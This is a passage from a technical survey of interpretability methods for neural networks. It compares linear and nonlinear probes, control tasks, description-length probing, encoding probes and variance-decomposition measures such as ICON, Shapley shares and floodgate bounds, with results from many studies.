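The definition of V-information also covers a linear probe, with H as the input and the concept label Z as the target. For a yes-or-no label, the usual family V is logistic regression, and the V-information is the label's entropy minus the probe's average log loss. If the labels are evenly split, the entropy is 0.69 nats, so a probe with a log loss of 0.20 nats has extracted 0.49 nats. A probe score and an observed share are therefore the same kind of quantity, but a high I_V(H→Z) implies nothing about I_V(Z→Y).

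### Why the family has to be stated

If the family of functions is unrestricted, some function of the activations H predicts Y perfectly. This is because the logits are a function of the activations at the final layer, and also of the activations at all positions together at any earlier layer. The same is true of any network, trained or not, so we learn nothing about how the network works from an unrestricted score of 1 from H to Y.

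With a restricted family, computation can also increase the information that an observer can use. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But ordinary language-processing methods can extract almost nothing from the ciphertext, so decrypting it raises the V-information from about zero to a large value. Computation can't increase mutual information in this way, because of the data processing inequality.

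In the toy network, if a further layer computed Z² and added it to H, linear R-squared for Y would rise from 0.4 to 1, even though Z² is a function of an entry already in H. In the same way, a linear probe score can rise from one layer to the next without any new information entering the network. Such a rise shows that the network has converted existing information into a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

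Restricting the family also makes estimates practical when H has many entries. For linear predictors of limited size, Xu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks like 1/√n and depends on the number of entries only through the norm of the activation vectors.

### What a nonlinear probe can find

The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers between the activations and the label. It can find information that no linear probe can. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, embedded two independent variables, a and b, each either −1 or 1, in a 64-entry vector. The label was whether a and b were equal. The four combinations form a square with equal labels at opposite corners, so no straight line separates the labels. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501, where 0.5 is chance, while a quadratic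 probe, which can use the product ab, reached 1.000.

Lee and Kondor also give a reason for choosing quadratic probes as the next step up from linear ones. If two networks produce the same logits on every input, then, under mild conditions, a linear map plus a constant shift turns the final activations of one into those of the other. A probe's success shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems the network has. They prove that, among families of probes that form a finite-dimensional linear space, only the polynomials up to some fixed degree are unaffected by every such change of coordinates. Linear probes are the degree 1 case, and quadratic probes are the degree 2 case. The theorem doesn't cover MLPs of a fixed size, which don't form a linear space because adding two of them generally gives a larger one. Their first layer can still absorb any such change of coordinates,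 so the theorem isn't an argument against using them.

A linear probe can also miss information that a trained network has access to. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained the image model DINOv2 to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background always matched the bird. At layer 9 they applied LEACE, a method that removes the linearly readable part of a concept. A newly fitted linear probe for the background then had an AUROC of only 0.59 at that layer, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. LEACE had made the average activations equal for the two backgrounds, but the way the entries varied together still differed between them. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again. The later layers therefore had access to information that a researcher using only a linear probe at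 layer 9 would have concluded was gone.

### When the probe does the computing

The experiment with a and b also illustrates the case against nonlinear probes. Activations can contain both variables without the network ever comparing them, and the probe then makes the comparison itself. OthelloGPT, for example, represents whether a stone belongs to the player about to move. A nonlinear probe can combine this with whose turn it is to work out whether the stone is black or white, so the probe's success doesn't show that the network represents colour.

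Lee and Kondor predicted whether a subject and a verb agree in number. They trained linear probes on the activations for each word, then combined the two sets of scores. In three models from Pythia, a family of open language models, a linear combination had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, and a product of two weighted sums had 0.90 to 0.96. But the subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, so the network never processed them together and can't have computed whether they agree. The probe computed agreement from features for singular and plural that were already linearly readable.

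A nonlinear map with enough capacity can find structure in almost any set of activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) tested maps between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm the network might be running. Sufficiently complex nonlinear maps achieved nearly perfect alignment for every model, including models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to that level of alignment only for the fully trained model.

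This problem can affect linear probes too. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a logistic probe was 92.8% accurate on indirect-object identification in an untrained Pythia-6.9B. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. A randomly initialised network scrambles its input but preserves much of the information in it, and even a linear probe can use that information when the vector has thousands of entries. Crediting a probe score to learning therefore requires comparing it with the score from an untrained network.

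The choice of probe depends on the claim. A high score from a nonlinear probe shows that later layers could in principle compute the label from H. A high score from a linear probe is stronger evidence that the label is already available, because a language model's components read the activations mainly through weighted sums.

### Control tasks, code lengths and mutual information

Researchers were debating how powerful a probe should be long before they probed current models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a good score reflects the activations or the probe's own ability to learn. They trained one probe to predict 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same tags at random and trained a second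 probe to predict it. A probe can learn these random tags only by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the large MLP could have done nearly as well by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

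A weakness of this method is that the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, because the random tag is a function of the word and the activations encode the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after its own method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74% on the control task. By that score it would have counted as the least selective option, although it had looked like the most selective in other tests.

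Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their online code works as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, at log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, each.
2. Sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
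3. The sender encodes the next block with the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until the receiver has every label.

The total is low only if the probe predicts well after training on few examples. It therefore combines the log loss used in V-information with a penalty for needing more examples to learn the probe. A second version applies a penalty to the complexity of the probe's weights directly, and the two versions gave similar results.

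On ELMo's layer 0, where a word's vector doesn't depend on the sentence around it, a large MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173). On layer 1, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96, or about 0.54 and 0.10 bits per tag. The results hardly changed across ten probe settings, so researchers no longer had to choose the probe's size by hand.

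Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to estimate the mutual information between label and activations, any probe's log loss gives a lower bound. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. But they acknowledged that their argument has an awkward consequence. Two different sentences practically never produce the same activations, so the activations identify the sentence and contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

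Pimentel and colleagues therefore compared activations with a baseline given only the word. The activations of BERT, another early language model, had more estimated information about part of speech than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later showed that such baselines and control tasks are equivalent if both are random.

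Pimentel and colleagues' argument is correct for mutual information, but the true value would be the same for nearly every layer and network, which is a reason to measure something else. They acknowledge that the field needs a formal definition of "ease of extraction", and V-information with a limited family of probes provides one. The disagreement with Hewitt and Liang is then about which family to choose.

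### Nonlinear probes on current language models

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, nonlinear probes do little better than linear ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear and MLP probes in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01. For probes of whether medical answers are true, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.037 from using an MLP. The paper calls this gain negligible because the uncertainty intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 conditions. But overlapping intervals are weak evidence that there is no difference, and an average gain of that size could be real.

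Whether an MLP does better than a linear probe can depend on the amount of data. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), a study of labels for students' misconceptions and the concepts behind exercises, the MLP did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small dataset. On a dataset with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. An MLP has more weights to fit, so with little data it can fail to beat a linear probe even when there is a real nonlinear component.

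A probe's score also depends on its training settings. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses probes to detect whether an AI agent has read text containing malicious instructions. The linear probe had a mean AUROC of 0.964, and an MLP with shortcut connections had 0.897. All probes had the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, which may not have suited the larger ones.

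*Auditing the Judge* (2026), on checking a model's reasoning from internal signals, reports the opposite result. An MLP beat logistic regression in all 84 comparisons. With each probe at its best setting, the gap was 0.054 to 0.156 AUROC. But the probes also differed in how they were trained and in whether they averaged several models, and the linear probe was still improving as it received input from more attention heads. The study doesn't attribute the gap to nonlinearity alone.

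Few of these comparisons include a control for what the probe could learn by itself. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, included one for 25 language models and six languages. They probed for inflection, such as plural or past tense, and for the lexeme, the dictionary word behind a form ("walk" for "walked"). Linear probes for inflection were more than 90% accurate in most layers, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. Selectivity for lexemes was near zero, but this may be a result of the design, because a word's form nearly determines its lexeme, just as it determines the random control label. On lexemes, the MLP was slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths but less selective, so some of its advantage was probably memorisation.

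In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), two decoders failed to recover the answer from the activations in 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, and a more complex decoder, an MLP, succeeded in 5 of those 10. On a task about the colours of objects, the correct answer was among the MLP's top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time in all six models. In a control with random labels, the figure was 88 to 99%, so the MLP's apparent success was not evidence that the activations contained the colour.

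A control aimed at a specific shortcut is more informative than random labels, which Barez and colleagues still present as the standard baseline. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation vector into another run will succeed. Copies from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels score higher than the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

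### Why the weights differ from the concept's direction

Researchers often treat the weight vector w as the direction in which the network represents the concept. But a probe's weights also have to cancel out everything else that varies in the activations. Suppose that H has two entries,

H = (Z + N, N),

where N is an unrelated feature, independent of Z and with the same variance. When Z rises by 1, the activations move by (1, 0), so this is the direction of the concept. The best probe has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry removes N and leaves Z exactly. The second entry gets a large weight although it contains no information about Z by itself.

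If a concept is independent of everything else in the data, the best linear probe for it has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹v, where v is the concept's direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Fel and colleagues take this result from neuroimaging work by Haufe and colleagues, which distinguishes the "filter" that detects a signal from the "pattern" in which the signal appears. A researcher can find v by predicting the activations from the concept, as an encoding probe does. For a yes-or-no concept, v is proportional to the difference between the average activations with and without it. If the concept is correlated with other features in the prompts, this difference also includes components along their directions.

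The distinction matters for amnesic probing, which removes a concept from the activations to see whether behaviour changes. Removing the component along (1, −1) from the example leaves N + Z/2 in both entries, and a new linear probe still recovers Z with an R-squared of 0.2. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves only N, which contains no information about Z.

Fel and colleagues tested both directions on the bird photographs, this time with DINOv2 frozen. They trained linear and nonlinear classifiers on its activations, penalising any dependence on the background along the chosen direction, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With the direction of a least-squares probe, accuracy was about 61% for the linear classifier and 63% for the nonlinear one. With the difference of averages, it was above 94% for both. The probe's direction separated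 the backgrounds well, but the activations varied little along it, so the classifiers could still use the background through other directions.

The difference of averages can also be a better detector than a logistic probe when the data change. In the study of medical answers, its AUROC was 0.070 higher on average on the style of text that was hardest for the probes.

In the toy network, different probe weights recover Z equally well, such as (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). The concept does have a unique direction, (1, 0, 1), which is how H moves when Z rises by 1. But this direction includes D, which has no effect on Y, so it doesn't show which copy of Z the output depends on.

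## Variance shares measured by observing trained networks

Percentages of activation variance also include the unused copy D. In the toy network, each of the three entries of H has a variance of 1, and Z accounts for two of them, so Z explains 67% of the activations' variance. That figure would still be 67% if the output were Y = W, even though Z would then explain none of the output.

The percentage also depends on the scale of each entry. If the network stored W at ten times its present size and later multiplied it by a tenth of the present weight, every output would be the same, but Z's share of the activations' variance would fall to 2/102, or about 2%. Interpreting a claim that a concept explains some percentage of the variance therefore requires knowing whether the percentage refers to the variance of the activations or of the output. Most of the studies that name concepts use the variance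 of the activations.

### Encoding probes

An encoding probe reverses the usual direction and predicts the activations from a set of concepts. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict every entry of H from several groups of features at once. They measured the unexplained variance on held-out data,

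UV = (residual sum of squares) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R².

Then they removed one group, refitted the regression and recorded how much UV rose. The rise is the part of the activations' variance that only the removed group explains.

The models were BERT and three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers and 768 entries per activation vector. In the basic version of wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet removing the speaker's identity from the encoding probe raised UV less than removing the acoustic or the phonetic features did. But in the top layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, the regression explained almost nothing without the speaker's identity. Removing the phonetic features made hardly any difference in those layers, although an ordinary probe could still recover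 the speech sounds.

A concept can be easy to decode and still explain little of the activations' variance. Fel and colleagues point out that a direction can predict a concept almost perfectly even when the gap between activations with and without the concept is small, provided the activations in each group vary even less along that direction. For example, suppose a concept is present half the time, the first entry of H is 0.1 when it is present and −0.1 when it is absent, and the second entry is an unrelated feature with variance 1. A linear probe is always right, but the concept explains only 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the activations' variance.

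For BERT, removing word meanings raised UV more than removing grammatical features, but each group explained variance that the other could not. This is evidence against the idea that grammar is decodable only because it correlates with word identity. The rankings are tentative because a group's contribution depends on how richly the researcher describes it. For example, describing speech sounds by a full set of probabilities gave a higher R-squared than naming only one sound for each moment. The regression is also linear and, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, cannot show what the model computes with any of these features.

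### The ICON decomposition

Removing features one at a time leaves unassigned the variance that several of them share. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) assigns all of it. The method was designed to check image models for shortcuts, such as a skin-cancer detector's reliance on the ruler in the photograph. It explains the variance of a layer's activations. At the last layer, these are the model's logits or its numerical prediction, so the method explains the variance of the output.

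The method has two steps, after scaling every concept and every entry of H to variance 1:

1. Partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the activations that have the largest possible covariance. It subtracts what each sum accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The true outcome, such as the diagnosis, counts as one of the concepts.
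2. Within each pair, the method orders the concepts by the size of their weights. It regresses the activation sum on them one by one and credits each concept with the variance that it adds.

The share for concept k is then

Σᵢ ‖γᵢ‖²·SSᵢₖ / Var(H),

where SSᵢₖ is the variance that concept k adds in pair i, and γᵢ measures how strongly each entry of H follows that pair. The shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 1. When concepts are correlated, the one with the larger weight gets all the variance they share. This is a convention, chosen to avoid crediting concepts that merely correlate with an important one.

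Rane and colleagues tested the convention on 90 small networks trained on synthetic images. They obtained the true shares by changing each variable in the program that generates the images. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 0.34 | 0.52 |
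| Second from last | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON's advantage is limited to the hidden layers. For a single output, the drop in R-squared when a concept is left out of an ordinary regression was slightly more accurate. The variables that affected the images were also all independent of one another, so the test doesn't show how ICON performs when two correlated concepts both matter. The convention of giving shared variance to one concept would do the most harm in that case.

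The largest application was a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. True age explained about 77% of the variance in its predictions, all the other named concepts together explained little, and about 22% remained unexplained. The 77% adds little information beyond the network's accuracy, because the network had an R-squared of 0.75 for predicting age and the squared correlation between two variables is the same in both directions. Age explains the predictions because it correlates with the shape of the brain, not because the network receives it as an input.

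The small shares are more useful. Employment status had the second-highest linear probe score, 0.36, after age, but its ICON share was 0.000. A separate test found no significant dependence of the prediction on employment status once age and the other leading concepts were known. In a second network, which classified people as binge drinkers or controls with 60% accuracy, sex had the largest share at the output. Retraining on data where sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced the accuracy to 53%, close to chance, so the network had mostly been using sex.

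### Text embeddings, personas and dictionaries

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, divided the variance of a text embedding, not of the generated image. A diffusion transformer generates an image from noise in many small steps, guided by vectors that a text encoder computes from the prompt. Their prompts described two objects, as in "red square above and to the left of blue circle". They divided the variance of the vector for the second shape word ("circle"), first as it leaves the T5 text encoder and then after a small network inside the image generator has transformed it.

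They modelled this vector as a sum of four parts, one for each factor in the table. A factor's marginal share is the R-squared of a model that uses only that factor, and its partial share is the drop in R-squared when the full model omits it.

| Factor | Encoder output, marginal | Encoder output, partial | After the small network, marginal | After the small network, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
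| Second shape | 51.4% | 37.5% | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Second colour | 4.7% | 4.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| First shape | 18.9% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Spatial relation | 12.1% | 12.1% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| All four together | 73.2% | | 53.4% | |

For the encoder output, the marginal shares add up to 87.1%, more than the four factors explain together, and the partial shares add up to 59.3%. The sums differ because the two shapes in a prompt are never the same, so knowing one gives information about the other, and 13.9% of the variance could be credited to either. The relation is independent of the other factors, so its marginal and partial shares are equal.

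The spatial relation's share of the variance rises from 12.1% to 21.3%, and Wang, Fan and Pan conclude that the image generator amplifies the information about the relation. But these are percentages of two different totals, so the share could have risen because the relation's own variance grew or because the variance from other sources shrank.

Other studies measure how much of the activations' variance a group of directions explains together. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three language models play 275 roles and found the main directions in which the average activations differed between roles. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, these directions explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues suggest that the rest relates to the content and syntax of the responses.

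*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied indirect-object identification, the choice between two names described earlier, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The whole SAE explained 99.7% of the activations' variance at the last position. The ten features with the largest values explained 84%, but the fifteen features that responded selectively to names explained only 30.7%. These shares don't measure how much the features affect the choice between the two names, since the logits may depend on directions with little variance.

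### Shares of the output's variance

*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) predicts the essay marks given by DeBERTa, a language model, from measurable features of the text, for six combinations of essay topic and marked trait. Features grouped according to theory explained 33% to 57% of the variance in the marks, and groups found by factor analysis explained 43% to 86%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curves and interactions, explained 81% to 95% on held-out essays.

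The model was the same each time, so the researcher's choices changed the "explained" share by a factor of two or more. Part of the gap may come from condensing the features into groups and part from the forest's flexibility. The highest figure is the best lower bound on what the features can predict, but it doesn't show that DeBERTa computes them.

A linear predictor can miss nearly all the variance in a network's output. In *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained small networks and fitted a linear model to each network's output. For a network that had learned x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, the linear model's R-squared was −0.01, because the function is symmetrical around zero, like the parabola in the toy network. For networks trained on real data, R-squared was 0.67 for concrete strength, 0.70 for house prices and 0.92 for medical costs.

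The linear imitation explained 92% of the variance in the network's output but had none of the network's advantage over linear regression. Against the true medical costs, the network had an R-squared of 0.87, while the imitation had 0.78, the same as a linear regression fitted directly to the costs. The share of variance explained weights each deviation by its square, which may not reflect how much that deviation matters to the person using the model.

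Several studies of language models use the model's stated confidence in its answer as the output to be explained. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that in Gemma 3 27B, the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens had a correlation of 0.23 with stated confidence, so they explain only about 5% of its variance. Activations just after the answer explained substantially more.

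*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives figures for the same model at an earlier position, just before the answer. A ridge regression on the activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations to a separate, calibrated measure of confidence raised R-squared by 0.27, so about 0.12 of the 0.39 is variance that either could predict. Activations at the end of the question, before the model had read the answer options, explained almost none of the variance. These shares are for the whole vector H and are not divided among named features.

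A different denominator appears in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). As the title indicates, stated confidence varied more with whether the model later stood by its answer than with whether the answer was right. The study measures this with partial η², which is

(variance explained by the factor) / (variance explained by the factor + residual variance).

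Partial η² leaves the variance explained by other factors out of its denominator, so values for different factors don't add up to 1. The toy network has no residual, so partial η² would be 1 for both Z and W if any function were allowed. Standing by the answer also comes after the confidence report, so it can predict the report but can't have caused it.

### Correlations between a readout and behaviour

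A readout is a single number computed from the activations, usually the projection w·H onto a concept's direction. Some percentages of variance describe only the readout. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, R-squared is the share of variance in a personality trait's readout explained by the trait level requested in the prompt, and the calculation doesn't include the model's replies.

Other studies correlate a readout with behaviour. Squaring the correlation r gives the R-squared of the best straight-line fit, which is a lower bound on the share of variance that the readout predicts.

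| Readout | Behaviour | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the Assistant Axis, three models | Rate of harmful responses | 0.39 to 0.52 | 15% to 27% |
| Settled or open gains and losses, change within a pair of prompts | Change in the wager | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| The same | Change in risk preference | 0.001 | 0.0001% |

The first row comes from Lu and colleagues, whose Assistant Axis runs from the average activations of role-playing models to those of the default assistant. The further a model was from the assistant end, the more often it gave harmful responses. A curve might predict this rate better than a line does, but any function of this readout would be limited, because an angel and a demon are both far from the assistant and only the demon is likely to be harmful. The rate also averages over responses, so the share of variance explained could be quite different for individual responses.

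The other two rows come from *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026). People take different risks depending on whether earlier gains and losses have been settled or exist only on paper. Walsh and Barkett defined a direction as the difference between Gemma 3 4B's average activations on "settled" and "open" prompts. They then asked the model for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5.

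Across all prompts, wagers were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation increase in the projection. Controlling for the subject of the story, the amounts involved, the source of the prompt and similar properties reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original association came from differences between kinds of prompt.

The within-pair correlations compare each prompt with its twin, which differs in whether the gain or loss is settled. They are close to zero, but settling an account could still affect wagers. If it changed every wager by the same amount, the change in wager would not vary with the change in projection, and r would be 0. The average difference in wager between twins would reveal such an effect.

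*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared distances between concepts in the activations with distances between the output distributions they produce. Straight-line distances in the activations correlated with the output distances at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.71 for letters, 0.53 for months and 0.36 for ages, giving r² values of 79%, 50%, 28% and 13%. The plots had clear nonlinear patterns, and distances measured along the curve on which the concepts lie matched behaviour better. Because a straight-line measure can depend this much on the shape of a representation, a low r² is weak evidence that a readout and the behaviour are unrelated, unless someone has also looked at the scatterplot or used one of the measures that assume no particular function.

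### Marginal, unique and Shapley shares

There are three common ways to report a share for two correlated features. Let R²(S) be the share of the output's variance that a set of features S predicts together.

- The marginal share of Z is R²(Z), ignoring all other features.
- The unique share of Z is R²(all features) − R²(all features except Z).
- The Shapley share starts with no features and adds them one at a time, crediting each with the rise in R². It averages the credit over all possible orders.

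Redell (2019), in *Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models*, describes adding features in a single fixed order as "first come first serve", because the first feature is credited with all the variance it shares with the others. Averaging over orders removes the dependence on one arbitrary order, and the shares add up to the total R².

Two networks illustrate the flaws of each share. The first is from an earlier example, where Y = W and the network ignores a feature Z whose correlation with W is 0.6. The second is the toy network, with the copy D listed as a separate feature. The shares in the table are calculated allowing any function of the features.

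| Network | Feature | Does the output depend on it? | Marginal | Unique | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = W | Z | No | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Y = W | W | Yes | 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Toy network | Z | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Toy network | D | No | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Toy network | W | Yes | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first network, only the unique share correctly gives Z nothing. In the toy network, Z's unique share is also 0 because D already provides everything Z could add, even though Z drives most of the output. The Shapley share divides the 0.6 equally between Z and its copy. A rule like ICON's, if it allowed curves, would give all of the 0.6 to whichever of the two came first. No rule based on these data can do better, because the two columns are identical.

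Explained variance is hard to divide among features even when they are only moderately correlated rather than exact copies. In Redell's simulations with three moderately correlated features, about half of the explained variance could not be assigned to a particular feature. In models of wine quality and forest fires, where the average absolute correlation between features was only 0.17, the share that could be assigned to individual features fell from nearly 90% to just under 70% as the models fitted the data more closely.

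The same result can also give different headline numbers, all of them accurate, depending on which share is reported. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) predicts recorded brain activity from features of GPT-2 XL. All the features together explained 9.2% of the variance in brain activity. The unique contribution of semantic features was 4.8% of the total variance, which is 52% of the explained part, and their Shapley share was 65% of the explained part.

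### Controlling for a feature without assuming a line

Unique shares usually come from linear regressions, which may not fully control for a feature. In the two simulations by Murrell and colleagues described earlier, the linear unique share of Z was far too high because the control variable W affected Y only through its square. In the first simulation, where Z adds nothing once W is known, using W² as the control lowered the linear share from 0.90 to 0.000035. Their nonlinear semipartial association, A(Y; Z and W) − A(Y; W), gives the right answer without anyone having to know the form of W's effect on Y.

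In the large-sample limit, this difference can be written as

(1 − A(Y; W))·(1 − exp(−2·I(Y; Z | W))),

where I(Y; Z | W) is the information that Z provides about Y once W is known. The first factor is what W leaves unexplained, and the second is a version of A for what remains. As long as W leaves something unexplained, the product is zero exactly when Z adds no information. In the same way, a researcher who controls for sentence length with a straight line may credit a grammatical feature with an effect that really belongs to a curve in length.

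A can differ from a share of variance, however. Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, instead use the unique share on the original scale, without assuming any function. They call it the minimum mean squared error gap. With C for all the control features together, it is

gap = E[(Y − E[Y|C])²] − E[(Y − E[Y|Z, C])²].

This is the increase in the smallest achievable squared error when Z is no longer available. Dividing it by Var(Y) gives the unique share, which researchers in sensitivity analysis call the total-effect index. The gap also equals

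½·E[(E[Y|Z = z₁, C] − E[Y|Z = z₂, C])²],

where z₁ and z₂ are two independent draws of Z from its distribution given C. In words: hold the controls fixed, draw Z twice, and see how far apart the expected outputs are. This form makes clear why the copy D reduces the unique share of Z to 0. Once D is fixed, both draws of Z are the same number.

The gap also includes interactions. In the film review example, where Y = S·(1 + 2Z), the intensifier Z had a marginal share of 0. Its unique share given the sentiment S is 0.2, which is the part that came from the interaction. The unique share of S is 1, because nobody can predict the sign of Y without S. The unique shares add up to more than 1, even though the features are independent.

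Zhang and Janson prefer the gap to Shapley shares because a Shapley share can be above zero for a feature that adds nothing once the others are known, such as Z in the first network of the table. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to predict Y from whichever features are available, but it is a false positive for someone who wants to know which features the network uses.

### Floodgate's lower bounds

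Estimating the gap directly requires a good estimate of E[Y|Z, C], which may be a complicated function. Floodgate gives a valid lower bound even if the estimate is poor. Let m be the true function E[Y|Z, C] and μ any working guess at it. Zhang and Janson define

f(μ) = E[Cov(m, μ | C)] / √E[Var(μ | C)]

and prove that f(μ) is never larger than the square root of the gap, with equality when μ = m. The procedure is:

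1. Fit μ on one part of the prompts, by any method, and use the remaining prompts for the next steps.
2. For each of those prompts, compute μ at its actual Z, and the average and variance of μ over the values that Z could have had given C.
3. Multiply Y by the difference between μ and its average. The mean of these products estimates the numerator of f(μ), and the mean of the variances estimates the square of the denominator.
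4. Divide, subtract a margin for sampling error, and replace a negative result by 0.

In the toy network, with W as the control, the true unique share of Z is 0.6. The guess μ = Z gives a valid but useless bound of 0, before the margin for sampling error, because Z and Z² are uncorrelated. The guess μ = |Z| has the wrong shape but rises on both sides of zero, and gives 0.53. The guess μ = Z² gives 0.6 exactly. Multiplying μ by a positive constant, or adding any function of W to it, does not change the bound.

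Step 2 requires the distribution of Z given C, which is hard to know for natural text. A researcher who fills templates at random knows it because she chose it. If the averages are hard to calculate, she can use random draws instead. Zhang and Janson found that two draws per observation worked almost as well as the exact values.

A useful upper bound is much harder to get. They prove that, without assumptions about the shape of m, a valid upper bound generally must exceed the gap by at least the variance that Z and C together leave unexplained. For a network, that variance is zero if C contains everything else in the prompt, since the prompt determines Y. But in natural text, the rest of the prompt often determines Z as well. For example, a sentence with a plural verb usually has a plural subject. C then acts like the copy D, and the gap shrinks towards zero.

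### The choice of prompts

All these shares are averages over a set of prompts, so they depend on which prompts are used. In the toy network, the contribution of Z is √0.6·(Z² − 1)/√2. If every prompt has Z = 1 or Z = −1, then Z² is always 1, the contribution is 0, and Y reduces to √0.4·W. The share of Z falls from 0.6 to 0, although the network's weights have not changed. If Z instead has a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2, its contribution has a variance of 9.6, compared with 0.4 for W, and its share rises to 0.96.

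The prompts also determine which features are correlated. Rane and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on a skin-cancer network, using the dark ring of a microscope lens, an artefact absent from its training images. Without changing the network, they added the ring to more and more of the melanoma images in the test set, which raised its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The ring's importance according to a linear probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, while its ICON share stayed below 1% in the last two layers. That low ICON share depends on including the diagnosis among the concepts. If the concept that the network really uses is missing from the list, ICON can attribute importance to a correlated one instead.

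Reweighting can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative set of prompts. Zhang and Janson describe a version of floodgate that gives more weight to kinds of observation that are too rare in the sample. It works if Y depends on Z and C in the same way in the sampled population and the population of interest. A trained network's output always depends on the complete prompt in the same way, but its dependence on a few named features can change because the other features may be distributed differently. Reweighting also can't supply values that never occur. Prompts with Z = 1 and Z = −1 contain no information about the output at Z = 0 or Z = 2, so no weighting would recover the 0.6.

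## Variance shares measured by changing the feature

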